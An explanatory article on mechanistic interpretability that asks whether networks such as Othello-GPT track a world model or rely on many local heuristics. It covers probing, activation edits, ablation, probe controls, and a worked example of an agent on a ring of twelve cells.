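# How to test whether a neural network uses a world model or a collection of heuristics

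## World models, heuristics and the tools for looking inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, are set by training rather than by a person. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs fit the data. The people who train a network therefore know what task it does and how well, but not what method it uses. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the method by examining the calculation. Researchers in the field disagree about whether a network that does well at a task keeps an internal record of the situation its inputs describe or relies on many local rules.

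Much of the argument has been about Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and every trapped disc then changes colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent world representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares in order of play, drawn from the 60 squares on which a player can put a disc, with nothing to show the board, the colours or that there are two players. The network was trained only to predict the next square in the list. On games outside the training set, its top prediction is an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network with untrained weights.

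This is hard because whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs now on the board, and those depend on the whole history of the game, since a disc can change colour many times. A person with the same list would set up a board and replay the moves. The network has no board, and there are far too many possible games for it to have stored them all, so the question is what it has learned instead.

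### A driver with a map and a driver with remembered turns

A driver might keep a street map in mind and track their position on it. They would use the same map and position to work out the way to the station, the distance to the river and whether the next left is a dead end. If a bridge closed, one correction to the map would change every route that used the bridge.

Another driver has no map and relies on remembered turns, such as going left at the bakery for the station or keeping right of the church for the hospital. This driver may do just as well on familiar trips. Some of the remembered turns can be wrong, as long as others usually outweigh them. But learning that the bridge is closed helps this driver only when a remembered turn refers to the bridge.

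The map and the position on it correspond to a *world model*, an internal representation of the situation's state that the network uses to produce its outputs. A *state variable* is a quantity inside the network that represents one aspect of that state, such as the contents of one Othello square. A *query* is any question or prediction whose correct answer depends on the state, and a *consumer* is a later computation in the network that reads a state variable. The remembered turns correspond to a *heuristic ensemble*, or bag of heuristics, which is a collection of many rules, each local and only partly reliable, whose results combine to produce the output without a shared record of the state.

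"World model" has stronger meanings elsewhere. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, by Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, describes a scale that the computer scientist Jacob Andreas proposed, with models of the solar system as examples. A lookup table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map shows where the planets are. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow, and a full simulator can work out what would happen if the Sun were heavier. The definition used here requires only something like the map, a record of the current state.

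Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give that modest sense a mathematical form. Call the world $W$ (the Othello game), and let a function $\alpha$ turn it into the network's input (the list of moves). The early part of the network, $f_1$, turns the input into internal values. The network contains a world model $M$ if there is a readout function $g$ such that

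$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w) \quad \text{for every } w \text{ in } W,$$

where $\varphi$ maps the world to a simplified description of it, such as the colour of each square. In practice the equality holds only approximately. Both $g$ and $\varphi$ must come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, because a complicated enough $g$ could work out the board by itself and the equation would then reveal little about the network. For the network to *use* $M$ as well, the route from input to output has to run through it.

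By this definition, a perfect score doesn't show whether a network uses a world model, so the evidence has to come from inside the network. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say the table has a model of the game.

### Inside a transformer

Othello-GPT is a *transformer*, the same type of network as the language models behind chatbots. Its input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are single moves here and pieces of words in a chatbot. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 512 numbers, and passes the vectors through eight *layers*. The values it computes along the way are its *activations*, which depend on the input, unlike its weights.

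Each layer adds something to the vector at every position in the sequence, and the running total is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and every layer works through it. A layer "reads" by multiplying the stream by a matrix of weights and "writes" by adding its result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out a rescaling operation, as

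$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream partway through that layer, once the attention part has added its output. Unrolled over all the layers, the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus the sum of everything that attention and MLP blocks have added so far. An investigator can therefore take one component's contribution out of the sum and see what changes.

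*Attention heads* move information between positions. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then copies some of the information from those positions into the stream at the current one. In Othello-GPT, a head at move 20 could copy in the fact that somebody played on D3 at move 7. Each layer has eight heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream separately.

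The other half of a layer is the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Each of its *neurons* takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function (one common choice replaces negative values with zero), and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. A neuron can therefore work like an if-then rule that promotes a particular conclusion when a particular pattern is present. This makes neurons an obvious place to look for heuristics, while a state variable is more likely to show up as a direction in the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

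Whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so any number of later components can read it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the stream to an addressable memory for this reason. This matters for the dispute because a shared record of the state has to persist and be readable by many components. The number and variety of components that read one state variable is its *fan-out*.

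A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Networks also appear to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. As a result, features overlap and can interfere with one another.

Othello-GPT also has limited depth. It has eight layers, while replaying a game one move at a time can take up to 60 successive steps. It can't keep a finished board and update it after each move, because a layer can fetch from earlier positions only what the layers below it have computed there. Whatever method the network uses must therefore do much of its work in parallel. This makes it harder to tell a world model from a collection of heuristics, because even a well-structured algorithm can look like many small local checks when its steps run in parallel.

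### Probing, editing and ablating

*Probing* tests whether a network's activations contain particular information. The experimenter runs the network on many inputs, saves the activations at some layer, and labels each with the true value of the quantity of interest, such as the contents of square E6. They then train a small classifier, the *probe*, to predict the label from the activations, and score it on inputs not used in training. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it computes only weighted sums. Success with such a simple probe suggests that the activations hold the information in an accessible form. Li, Hopkins and colleagues got poor results when they tried to recover the Othello board with linear probes, then succeeded with more powerful nonlinear ones. But Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use the information a probe finds, and that a powerful probe may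 be computing the answer itself.

An *activation edit* tests whether the network uses the information. The experimenter changes some activations in the middle of a run and lets the remaining calculation proceed as normal. The new values can come from a run on a different input, which is *activation patching*, or from adding a chosen direction to the stream, which is *steering*. For a set of components $S$ and replacement values $\tilde{h}_S$, the effect on input $x$ is

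$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the network and $M$ is now a measure of its output, such as the score of the correct answer. In Othello one would leave the list of moves alone, change E6 from white to black in the activations, and check whether the predicted moves become the legal moves of the altered board. Li and colleagues relied on edits of this sort for their claim that the board representation has a causal role.

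*Ablation* removes a component's contribution and measures how much worse the network does. In the formula above, $\tilde{h}_S$ becomes a value that carries no information about the current input: zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on an unrelated input. These choices can give different results, because zero may be a value the component never normally takes. If performance falls, the component was contributing. If performance doesn't fall, that is weaker evidence that the component wasn't contributing, because other components can carry the same information or make up for the loss.

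### How the dispute arose

The idea of an internal model predates AI. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism could carry a small-scale model of reality in its head and test actions on it before taking them. Language models train only on sequences of text, and critics held that their apparent competence could rest on "surface statistics", a long list of correlations, rather than on an internal model of whatever produced the text.

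Li, Hopkins and colleagues designed the 2022 experiment as a small, controlled version of that argument, and concluded that the network had an emergent world representation. In the letter *Does AI Understand the World?*, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, called the result a compelling demonstration that language models build world models. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, recalls being unimpressed because the probes were powerful enough to account for the result themselves. Mitchell reconsidered when the researcher Neel Nanda and collaborators showed that simple linear probes worked once the labels were changed.

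In July 2024 a group of student researchers working under Nanda posted an interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024). Their best guess was that the network's algorithm is just a collection of independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board, though they could not rule out a single succinct algorithm alongside the rules. Despite the title, the students accepted the 2022 claim that the activations encode the board. They doubted that the network has a tidy method for turning moves into a board or a board into legal moves. A network can compute a shared representation with a messy set of rules and still use that representation for everything.

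That distinction was mostly lost as the phrase spread. In February 2025 Mitchell discussed the report, cautioning that its conclusion was a conjecture, and judged that claims of abstract world models in large language models lacked strong evidence. In April Christopher Mims wrote in the Wall Street Journal, in *We Now Know How AI 'Thinks'*, that today's AIs simulate intelligence by learning an enormous number of rules of thumb. In September Quanta Magazine wrote that generative AIs appear to learn bags of heuristics "instead of world models". Both articles relied on another small network, which Keyon Vafa and colleagues had trained on taxi directions through Manhattan and whose outputs implied an impossible street map. The conclusions about generative AI as a whole were therefore based on a few small networks, one of which was the subject of a hedged interim report.

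Later papers have argued both sides. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses findings from inside networks to challenge the view that language models are collections of shallow correlations. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) warns that reading places and dates out of a language model's activations may reveal little more than which words tend to occur together. In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reported in *World Modeling in Transformers* that they had found a faithful street map inside a Manhattan network from Vafa's study, which puts the press's favourite example back in dispute.

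### Why the difference matters

Two networks with the same test score can perform differently once the inputs change. Mitchell gives the example of an image classifier for skin lesions that learned to associate rulers with cancer, because the malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had a ruler beside them. Another network played the video game Breakout well until researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. A rule tied to details of the training data fails when those details change, whereas a network that tracks the state may cope with a new situation, provided the state variables still take the right values there. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that people are often really arguing about whether good performance can be expected to continue beyond the test set.

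World models and reliable performance are less closely linked than press accounts imply. A very large collection of heuristics can handle many situations, and Mitchell acknowledges that today's language models are much less brittle than their predecessors. An accurate world model doesn't guarantee reliability either. Beckmann and colleagues argue that their network has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position on it.

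The distinction also matters in practice for controlling the network. If one state variable feeds every answer, an engineer can monitor it in one place, and a single edit should change all the answers that depend on it. With a collection of heuristics, the same correction might mean finding and altering hundreds of rules, and any the engineer missed would still affect the output as before. Even a correctly identified variable may not give reliable control, though. Barez and colleagues note that intervening on such a mechanism can work in one setting and fail in another.

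## What each account predicts

Consider an agent on a ring of 12 cells, numbered 0 to 11 clockwise. The agent starts in cell 0 and takes a series of steps, each to the next cell clockwise or anticlockwise. Cells 0–2 are red, 3–5 green, 6–8 blue and 9–11 yellow. Cell 0 has a gate, cell 5 a well and cell 10 a tower, and none of this ever changes. A network gets the list of steps, followed by one of three queries:

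- What colour is the current cell?
- Which landmark, if any, is one step clockwise?
- How many steps is the shortest way back to the start?

If the agent ends up in cell 4, the right answers are green, the well, and four. The example is invented, but simple enough for the two accounts to make different predictions about it.

### The definition, condition by condition

In the terms of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the world $W$ is the ring with the agent on it, and $\alpha$ turns it into the input $X$, here the steps and the query. The output $Y$ is a score for each possible answer. Cutting the calculation at some internal space $Z$ splits the network into $f_1$, from the input to $Z$, and $f_2$, from $Z$ to the output:

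$$W \xrightarrow{\alpha} X \xrightarrow{f_1} Z \xrightarrow{f_2} Y$$

In a transformer, $Z$ is the residual stream at every position after one chosen layer. If $Z$ covered only the last position, information from earlier positions could bypass it through later layers.

In this notation, the earlier equation for a world model $M$ becomes

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha,$$

where $\circ$ means "applied to the result of". On the ring, the description $\varphi_1$ discards everything except which cell the agent is in, and the readout $g$ could be a linear probe for the cell. Some trivial cases also satisfy this equation, so Li and colleagues add further conditions.

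A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it straight from the input:

$$\text{there is no simple } h_X : X \to M \text{ with } h_X = g \circ f_1.$$

This rules out models that a linear probe could already find in the input. If the agent walked along an endless line instead of a ring, its position would be the number of clockwise steps minus the number of anticlockwise ones. That is a weighted sum of the input, so a linear probe could read it from the raw steps. On the ring, net totals of −8, 4 and 16 clockwise steps all end in cell 4, while the totals in between end in other cells, so no linear probe on the raw steps can group them.

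Language models are a less clear case because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. Li and colleagues therefore think it would take more work to show that a language model *learned* the places and dates that researchers have read from its activations. As one control, they suggest replacing $f_1$ with a random function and checking whether an equally simple readout still succeeds.

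The model is *emergent* if no simple function can read it off the output either:

$$\text{there is no simple } h_Y : Y \to M \text{ with } h_Y \circ f_2 = g.$$

This rules out tasks that ask for the world model directly. If one query were "which cell is the agent in?", finding the cell represented inside the network would be unsurprising. The answers to the actual queries reveal less: "green" leaves three possible cells, and "four steps" leaves two. "The well" identifies the cell, but nine of the 12 cells have no landmark ahead. Requiring all three answers at once would violate the condition, since only cell 4 is both green and four steps from the start.

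So far nothing connects $M$ to what the network does next. $Z$ might have two parts, with the cell readable from one while $f_2$ uses only the other. A model is *causal* if it predicts some aspect $A$ of the output that varies from input to input. If $k$ extracts that aspect from $Y$, there must be a function $\varphi_2 : M \to A$ such that

$$k \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g.$$

It is *causally complete* if it determines the whole output, so that $f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$, where $\varphi_2$ now maps $M$ to $Y$. On the ring, the cell alone can't be complete, because the answer also depends on the query, but the cell and the query together could be. Li and colleagues give an example of an incomplete causal model, a neuron that Alec Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network that predicts the next character of Amazon reviews. Fixing the neuron at zero made the network write negative text,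 and fixing it at one made it write positive text, but the neuron doesn't determine the next character.

The causal condition can hold on every ordinary input even if $f_2$ does not read the cell from $Z$. If a network answers correctly and a probe can read the cell from $Z$, the two sides of the equation match because both are correct. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking the condition on values of $Z$ that no input produces, which an activation edit can supply. A network may also satisfy these equations for some inputs and not for others.

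### Three networks with the same score

Suppose three transformers answer every query correctly on trips of up to 20 steps.

*Network U* (for "unified") computes the cell once. An attention head adds up the steps, an MLP takes the remainder after division by 12, and the result goes into the residual stream, where each cell has its own direction. Three small lookups, one for each query, then read the result. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that a single transformer layer can run a counter in this way.

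*Network H* (for "heuristics") never computes the cell. It has separate rules for each query, and every rule reads the list of steps directly. One colour rule might be "if the trip has fewer than ten steps and the last four were clockwise, raise the score for green". Green is the best single guess in that case, but it is often wrong. A distance rule might be "if the number of steps is even, raise the scores for 0, 2, 4 and 6", which is always right but can't single out one distance by itself. With enough such rules, the correct answer gets the highest total score.

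*Network M* (for "mixed", unrelated to the $M$ in the formulas) has many rules like H's, except that they add evidence for cells instead of answers. Their outputs sum in the residual stream to the same 12-direction code that U has, and the same three lookups read that code.

### What the four tests would show

In U and M, the colour, landmark and distance lookups all use the same 12 directions as input, so the cell code has a fan-out of three. H has no such code, and the components that matter for colour overlap little with those that matter for distance. A probe alone could miss this difference. Suppose H computes all three answers on every run and then outputs the one requested. Green and four steps together imply cell 4, so a linear probe will find the cell in H's activations even though no part of H uses it.

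The editing test changes the cell code from 4 to 9 and leaves the steps unchanged. U and M should switch from green to yellow, from the well to the tower and from four steps to three. In H, editing the colour features changes only the colour, which can leave answers that fit no cell, such as yellow and four steps. Editing along the direction that the probe found is riskier, because at a layer where H already has its three answers, that direction combines all three, and the edit may change them all at once, as it would in U and M. An experimenter can detect this by editing at an earlier layer or by splitting the edit into parts, because in H one part will change only the colour.

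Removing the cell code from U reduces accuracy to chance on all three queries together. If every cell is equally common, the best blind guess gets 25% on colour, 17% on distance and 75% on landmarks, so each query has its own floor. Removing a rule from H lowers accuracy slightly on one query and doesn't affect the others, and each query has its own gradual ablation curve. M's curve is also gradual when the experimenter removes the rules that vote for cells, but its three queries get worse together because a wrong cell makes most of the answers wrong. The experimenter can therefore distinguish H from M by comparing results across queries, but not by the shape of the curve.

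As an example of a new combination, suppose that in training, colour and distance queries sometimes followed a trip all the way round the ring, but the landmark query never did. The landmark lookup in U and M should still work after such a trip, because the other two queries have trained those networks to find the final cell, and the lookup depends only on that cell. H's landmark rules have not been trained on such trips and should often fail. The choice of combination matters, because if training never included the landmark query from cell 4, none of the three networks could have learned that cell 5 has a well, and all of them would fail.

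In principle, trips longer than any in training should separate U from M, because U's sum still works while M's rules begin to pick the wrong cell. M's three answers should still agree, since they come from the same wrong cell, whereas H's often won't. But a real version of U might also fail on long trips. Liu and colleagues found that the parallel solutions transformers learn do poorly on sequence lengths absent from training, so failure on long inputs is weak evidence for heuristics.

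| Test | Network U | Network H | Network M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-out of the cell code | Three | No shared code | Three |
| Edit the cell from 4 to 9 | All answers fit cell 9 | Answers can change separately and conflict | All answers fit cell 9, if the edit comes after the votes |
| Remove components that process the steps | Sharp fall on all queries | Gradual fall, one query at a time | Gradual fall on all queries together |
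| Landmark query after a trip right round the ring | Correct | Many errors | Correct |
| Trips longer than in training | Correct, or wrong in agreement | Wrong, often in conflict | Wrong, mostly in agreement |

### Where the unity lies

M behaves like U in most rows of the table, but an investigator who studied only its early layers would take it for H. "Bag of heuristics" correctly describes how M computes the cell, and "world model" correctly describes how M uses it. Anyone who claims that a network has or lacks a world model therefore has to specify the variable, the layers that represent it, and the components that read it.

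Othello-GPT seems to use local rules both to build its board representation and to choose legal moves from it. The 2024 interim report on the network described a neuron that helps build the representation. It fires when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict each neuron's activity from the contents of the board and the latest move. A short decision tree explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Some of these neurons detect that a particular diagonal makes a move legal, so they apply local rules to a shared board that the earlier layers appear to build. How those layers build it is less clear. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* proposed one set of rules for how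 the MLPs work out which discs flip, tested it and found it wrong.

The shared state may also have an unexpected form. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on worked Sudoku solutions and found that it represents the board by rows, columns and boxes rather than cell by cell. Its last MLP layer, by contrast, has neurons that each fire when only one digit can go in a particular cell. Someone who probed only for the contents of single cells could have concluded that the network had no shared board.

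Arithmetic in language models looks more like what the heuristics account predicts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found neurons that each recognise a numerical pattern, such as a subtraction whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raise the scores of the matching answers. For each of the four basic operations, about 45% of the important neurons matter only for that operation. The rest also matter for at least one other, so even here the separation is partial.

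*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines heuristics from the structure of the task rather than in terms of neurons, and tests which high-level explanation best fits the model's behaviour. It allows that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

### What a transformer can run

A network with a world model might track the agent as a person probably would, by following it round the ring one step at a time. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) write each update as $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state after step $t$ and $x_t$ is the step. Since $s_t$ has to sit in a deeper layer than $s_{t-1}$, the depth limit described for Othello-GPT applies here too. At one layer per step, an eight-layer network could track the agent this way for only about eight steps.

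A network that writes out its reasoning can get around the limit by writing down the current cell and reading it back. The cell is then part of the input, so finding it in $Z$ no longer shows that the network learned a world model.

Within a single pass, a network can replace the chain of updates with one function $F$ that maps the starting state and the full list of steps directly to the current state. For the ring, $F$ adds the steps to the starting state and takes the remainder. If there is no such formula, the network can combine neighbouring steps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, which handles 60 steps in six rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that this works for every system with a finite number of states, with a depth that grows as the logarithm of the number of steps.

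A network of fixed depth can track state over sequences of any length if the updates break down algebraically into counters and simple memories, as they do on the ring. It cannot do this for arbitrary shuffles of five objects, unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of problems that theorists believe to be different, are the same. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) counts tracking a chess game in certain notations among the hardest cases. So the lack of a step-by-step tracker is poor evidence against a world model, and an investigator should compare only algorithms that the network could run.

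Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, listed candidate algorithms that a network could use to track shuffled objects and worked out in advance what a probe would find under each. With $T$ shuffles, step-by-step tracking predicts that a probe at layer $\ell$ can read the right state at a fraction $\ell/T$ of positions, while pairing predicts $2^\ell/T$. For 100 shuffles, the two predictions at layer 6 are 6% and 64%.

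None of the networks matched the step-by-step pattern, but some matched pairing. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then used something like pairing for the rest. The odd-or-even check is the same sort of rule as H's distance rule, but these networks combined it with a structured method. Networks that used the check generally did worse on long sequences, and sometimes only the order of the training data determined which method a network learned. Li, Guo and Andreas treat a match as necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses a given method, since an unlisted algorithm could produce the same pattern. A network can also keep a partial form of running state. For example, the taxi network of Beckmann and colleagues updates its position from estimates at several earlier moves.

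### Many local checks can be one algorithm

One objection to the whole contrast is that any fast parallel calculation looks like a mass of local checks. Binary addition is a standard example. At school one carries from right to left, waiting for each column before starting the next. A circuit of fixed depth can't wait, so it works out every carry separately. The carry into column $i$ is 1 if some column $j$ to its right has two 1s and every column in between has at least one:

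$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i} \Big( a_j \wedge b_j \wedge \bigwedge_{j<k<i} (a_k \vee b_k) \Big),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the digits of the two numbers, $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". For 64-digit numbers that makes 2,080 separate checks. Someone examining them one at a time would find no carrying anywhere, and might well report a bag of heuristics.

The reply is that one line generates all 2,080. Complexity theorists have a version of this problem, because each circuit handles inputs of only one size. They call a family of circuits *uniform* if a single program can produce the circuit for any size. By the same standard, a network's rules count as an algorithm if a short rule generates them all, and as a bag of heuristics if the only way to describe them is to list them. In network M, the rules for cell 4 might be the rules for cell 3 shifted by one. An investigator could test for this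 by working out the pattern from half of the cells and predicting the neurons for the other half before looking at them.

Some trained networks have such templates. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines networks that add two numbers and take the remainder. It explains their neurons as parts of one scheme, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. On the ring, an exact version could have one neuron that fires for cells 1, 4, 7 and 10 and another that fires for cells 0, 4 and 8. Each neuron looks like a loose heuristic on its own, but cell 4 is the only cell for which both fire.

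*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) raises the same possibility for the arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues described, which may be parts of circuits that work digit by digit. The evidence is a small qualitative study of one model, so it doesn't overturn the heuristic reading, but it does show that a list of pattern-matching neurons can't establish which explanation is right. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) notes that it is also still unclear when training favours algebraic shortcuts over other methods.

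A short generating rule wouldn't show that the network shares its state across queries. In one version of H, each query could have its own flawless counter. Every part would be an algorithm, and each counter would meet the formal definition of a causal world model for its own query. But correcting the colour counter would not change the landmark or distance answers. The definition doesn't require sharing, so fan-out needs a separate test.

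## Finding a candidate state variable

An investigator has to find a state variable before checking what reads it or what happens when it changes. The search starts with a description of the state, the $\varphi$ of the definition, such as the cell on the ring, the contents of each Othello square, or the current intersection for the taxi network. One state usually has several descriptions. The cell on the ring could be a number from 0 to 11, one of 12 unordered labels, or a point on a circle. If a network stores it as a point on a circle, a linear probe for the 12 labels can succeed while a linear probe for the number does badly, because cells 11 and 0 are neighbours on the circle but far apart as numbers. It therefore helps to write down several descriptions before looking at any activations.

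The next step is to train a separate probe on the residual stream after each layer. The test data should be whole sequences that the probe has never seen, because successive positions in a game such as Othello have almost the same board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, set aside 3.5 million Othello games for training their probes, used 512 others to decide when to stop training, and scored the probes on a further 1,000. Some variables need a harder test. A new town in a familiar country is a weak test of a probe for map coordinates, so *World Properties without World Models* also reports tests on whole continents absent from the probe's training data.

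### Probe directions and differences of means

For a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a square is empty, a linear probe supplies a direction in the residual stream. A simpler way to get one is to average the activations over the "yes" inputs and over the "no" inputs, and subtract:

$$d = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

The probe's direction can differ from the difference of means. Suppose one number in the stream is the state plus noise, and a second is the same noise alone. The best readout subtracts the second from the first, so the probe weights both. Only the first changes with the state, so the difference of means points along it alone. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter and the difference of means a pattern, and prefers the pattern for specifying a concept.

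Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked out how a probe can end up far from the direction that matters. They studied least-squares probes with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Along each principal component of the activations (one of the uncorrelated directions in which they vary), the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}(z, f)}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $z$ is the activation's coordinate along that component, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $f$ is the quantity to predict, and $n$ is the number of examples. With no penalty, a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a slight chance correlation. With a very large penalty, the weights become proportional to the covariance, which for a yes-or-no variable gives the difference of means.

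Emneby and colleagues compared probes trained with and without a penalty on a small transformer whose ideal internal state they could calculate exactly. The unpenalised probe had about a fortieth of the penalised probe's reading error, but its directions were almost perpendicular (89.8°) to those that worked best for editing, and edits along them barely changed the output. The penalised probe's directions were at 28.9°, and its edits were about 110 times more accurate. For birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B, edits with the unpenalised probe did no better than no edit at all. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by how well edits work. Anyone who does this needs fresh inputs for the editing test itself.

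The choice between the mean difference and a linear probe often matters little. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the mean difference with the direction from logistic regression, a common type of linear probe. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.94 to 0.99 in three cases, but 0.80 (an angle of about 37°) in a fourth, where the two classes overlapped more.

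### What the controls exclude

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, and chance is usually too low a baseline. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a probe for how a model resolves conflicting instructions reached an accuracy of 0.97, but a classifier given only surface facts, such as the type of instruction, reached 0.80.

One control repeats the procedure on an *untrained network*, a copy with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points out that random layers still preserve much of the structure in their input, so this control rules out the possibility that the architecture alone makes the state readable. It is less reliable for ruling out states that were already easy to read from the input, because random layers can also scramble that input. To rule those out, the investigator trains the same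 kind of probe on the *raw input*, which directly checks the "learned" condition.

Neither control fully measures how much a probe can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same in every sentence. Nothing in the language model could encode these labels, so a probe could get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this *control task*. On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% and an MLP probe 97.3%. On the random labels they scored 71.2% and 92.8%, so the MLP probe's success was much weaker evidence about the network. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The first layer of the language model they studied gave slightly higher accuracy than the second, but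 its selectivity was lower, at 26.0 points compared with 31.4.

For a state variable, the random labels should depend on whatever surface feature a probe might use. On the ring, for example, each pattern of the last four steps could get a random cell as its label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to position in a sequence. One control assigns a single random label to all examples at a given position, and another shuffles the true labels among those examples.

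### When the data already contain the state

The raw-input control matters most for language models. Texts about nearby towns share words for local food, weather and politics, and texts about people of the same era share that era's vocabulary. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows mathematically that if two place names or dates occur together at a rate that depends mainly on the distance between them, simple word vectors will contain coordinates that a linear probe can read.

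*World Properties without World Models* measured how much linear probes can recover from static word vectors, which summarise which words occur together and ignore context. The probes explained 50–59% of the variation in places' coordinates and 42–57% in the year when historical figures died. Published probes on Llama-2 had reached 88–91%, but most of that advantage lay in putting places in the right country and people in the right century, which richer word associations might also achieve. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which separate people and places that share a name, matched Llama-2-7B on year of death. The language model may still have a map or a timeline, but these probe results are poor evidence for one.

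Past observations can contain the state too. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a theorem by Floris Takens about systems that change according to a fixed smooth law. If the state has $n$ dimensions and the input is a series of single measurements, then under mild conditions $2n+1$ successive measurements are enough to determine the state. For example, a pendulum's state has two dimensions, its angle and speed, so five successive readings of the angle are enough to determine both. A network that merely kept the last five readings would contain the full state without having computed anything.

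### How a change of labels changed the Othello result

The list of moves in an Othello game always determines the board, so the test is whether the network has put the board into a form that is easy to read. Li, Hopkins and colleagues note that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, so that part of the board is easy to read from the start. The colours of the discs are harder to read.

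"Emergent World Representations" (2022) used probes to classify each square of an Othello board as black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. A nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong, but the same type of probe always got at least 25.4% wrong on the untrained network, so it couldn't have been working out the whole board from the moves by itself. The paper concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

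Nanda and colleagues kept the network and changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Linear probes now reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the colour labels. The reason is a small piece of algebra. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a disc that is "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc's colour, with $+1$ for black, is then

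$$c = s \times t.$$

A weighted sum can't multiply two signs, so a linear probe for colour fails even when $s$ and $t$ are both easy to read. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication, and the 2022 probes probably did. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that classified every empty square correctly and the colour of the rest at chance would score about 76%, which would account for the 75%.

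A failed linear probe rules out only the description of the board that it tested, so the first verdict applied only to that description. Someone who tries enough descriptions may also find one that works by luck, and any that succeeds should be tested on fresh data with its own controls. In the 2023 work, guessing the most common content of each square at each move gave a useful baseline of 61.8% accuracy. But the probe on an untrained network scored only about 35%, which is worse than always guessing "empty", so the 2022 figures for untrained networks are probably the fairer comparison.

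Nanda and colleagues also probed each layer to find the first at which all 64 squares were readable and the first at which the legal moves were. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. In those positions the network can't have derived the moves from a finished board. It may use simpler checks, since late in the game an empty square is more likely to be a legal move.

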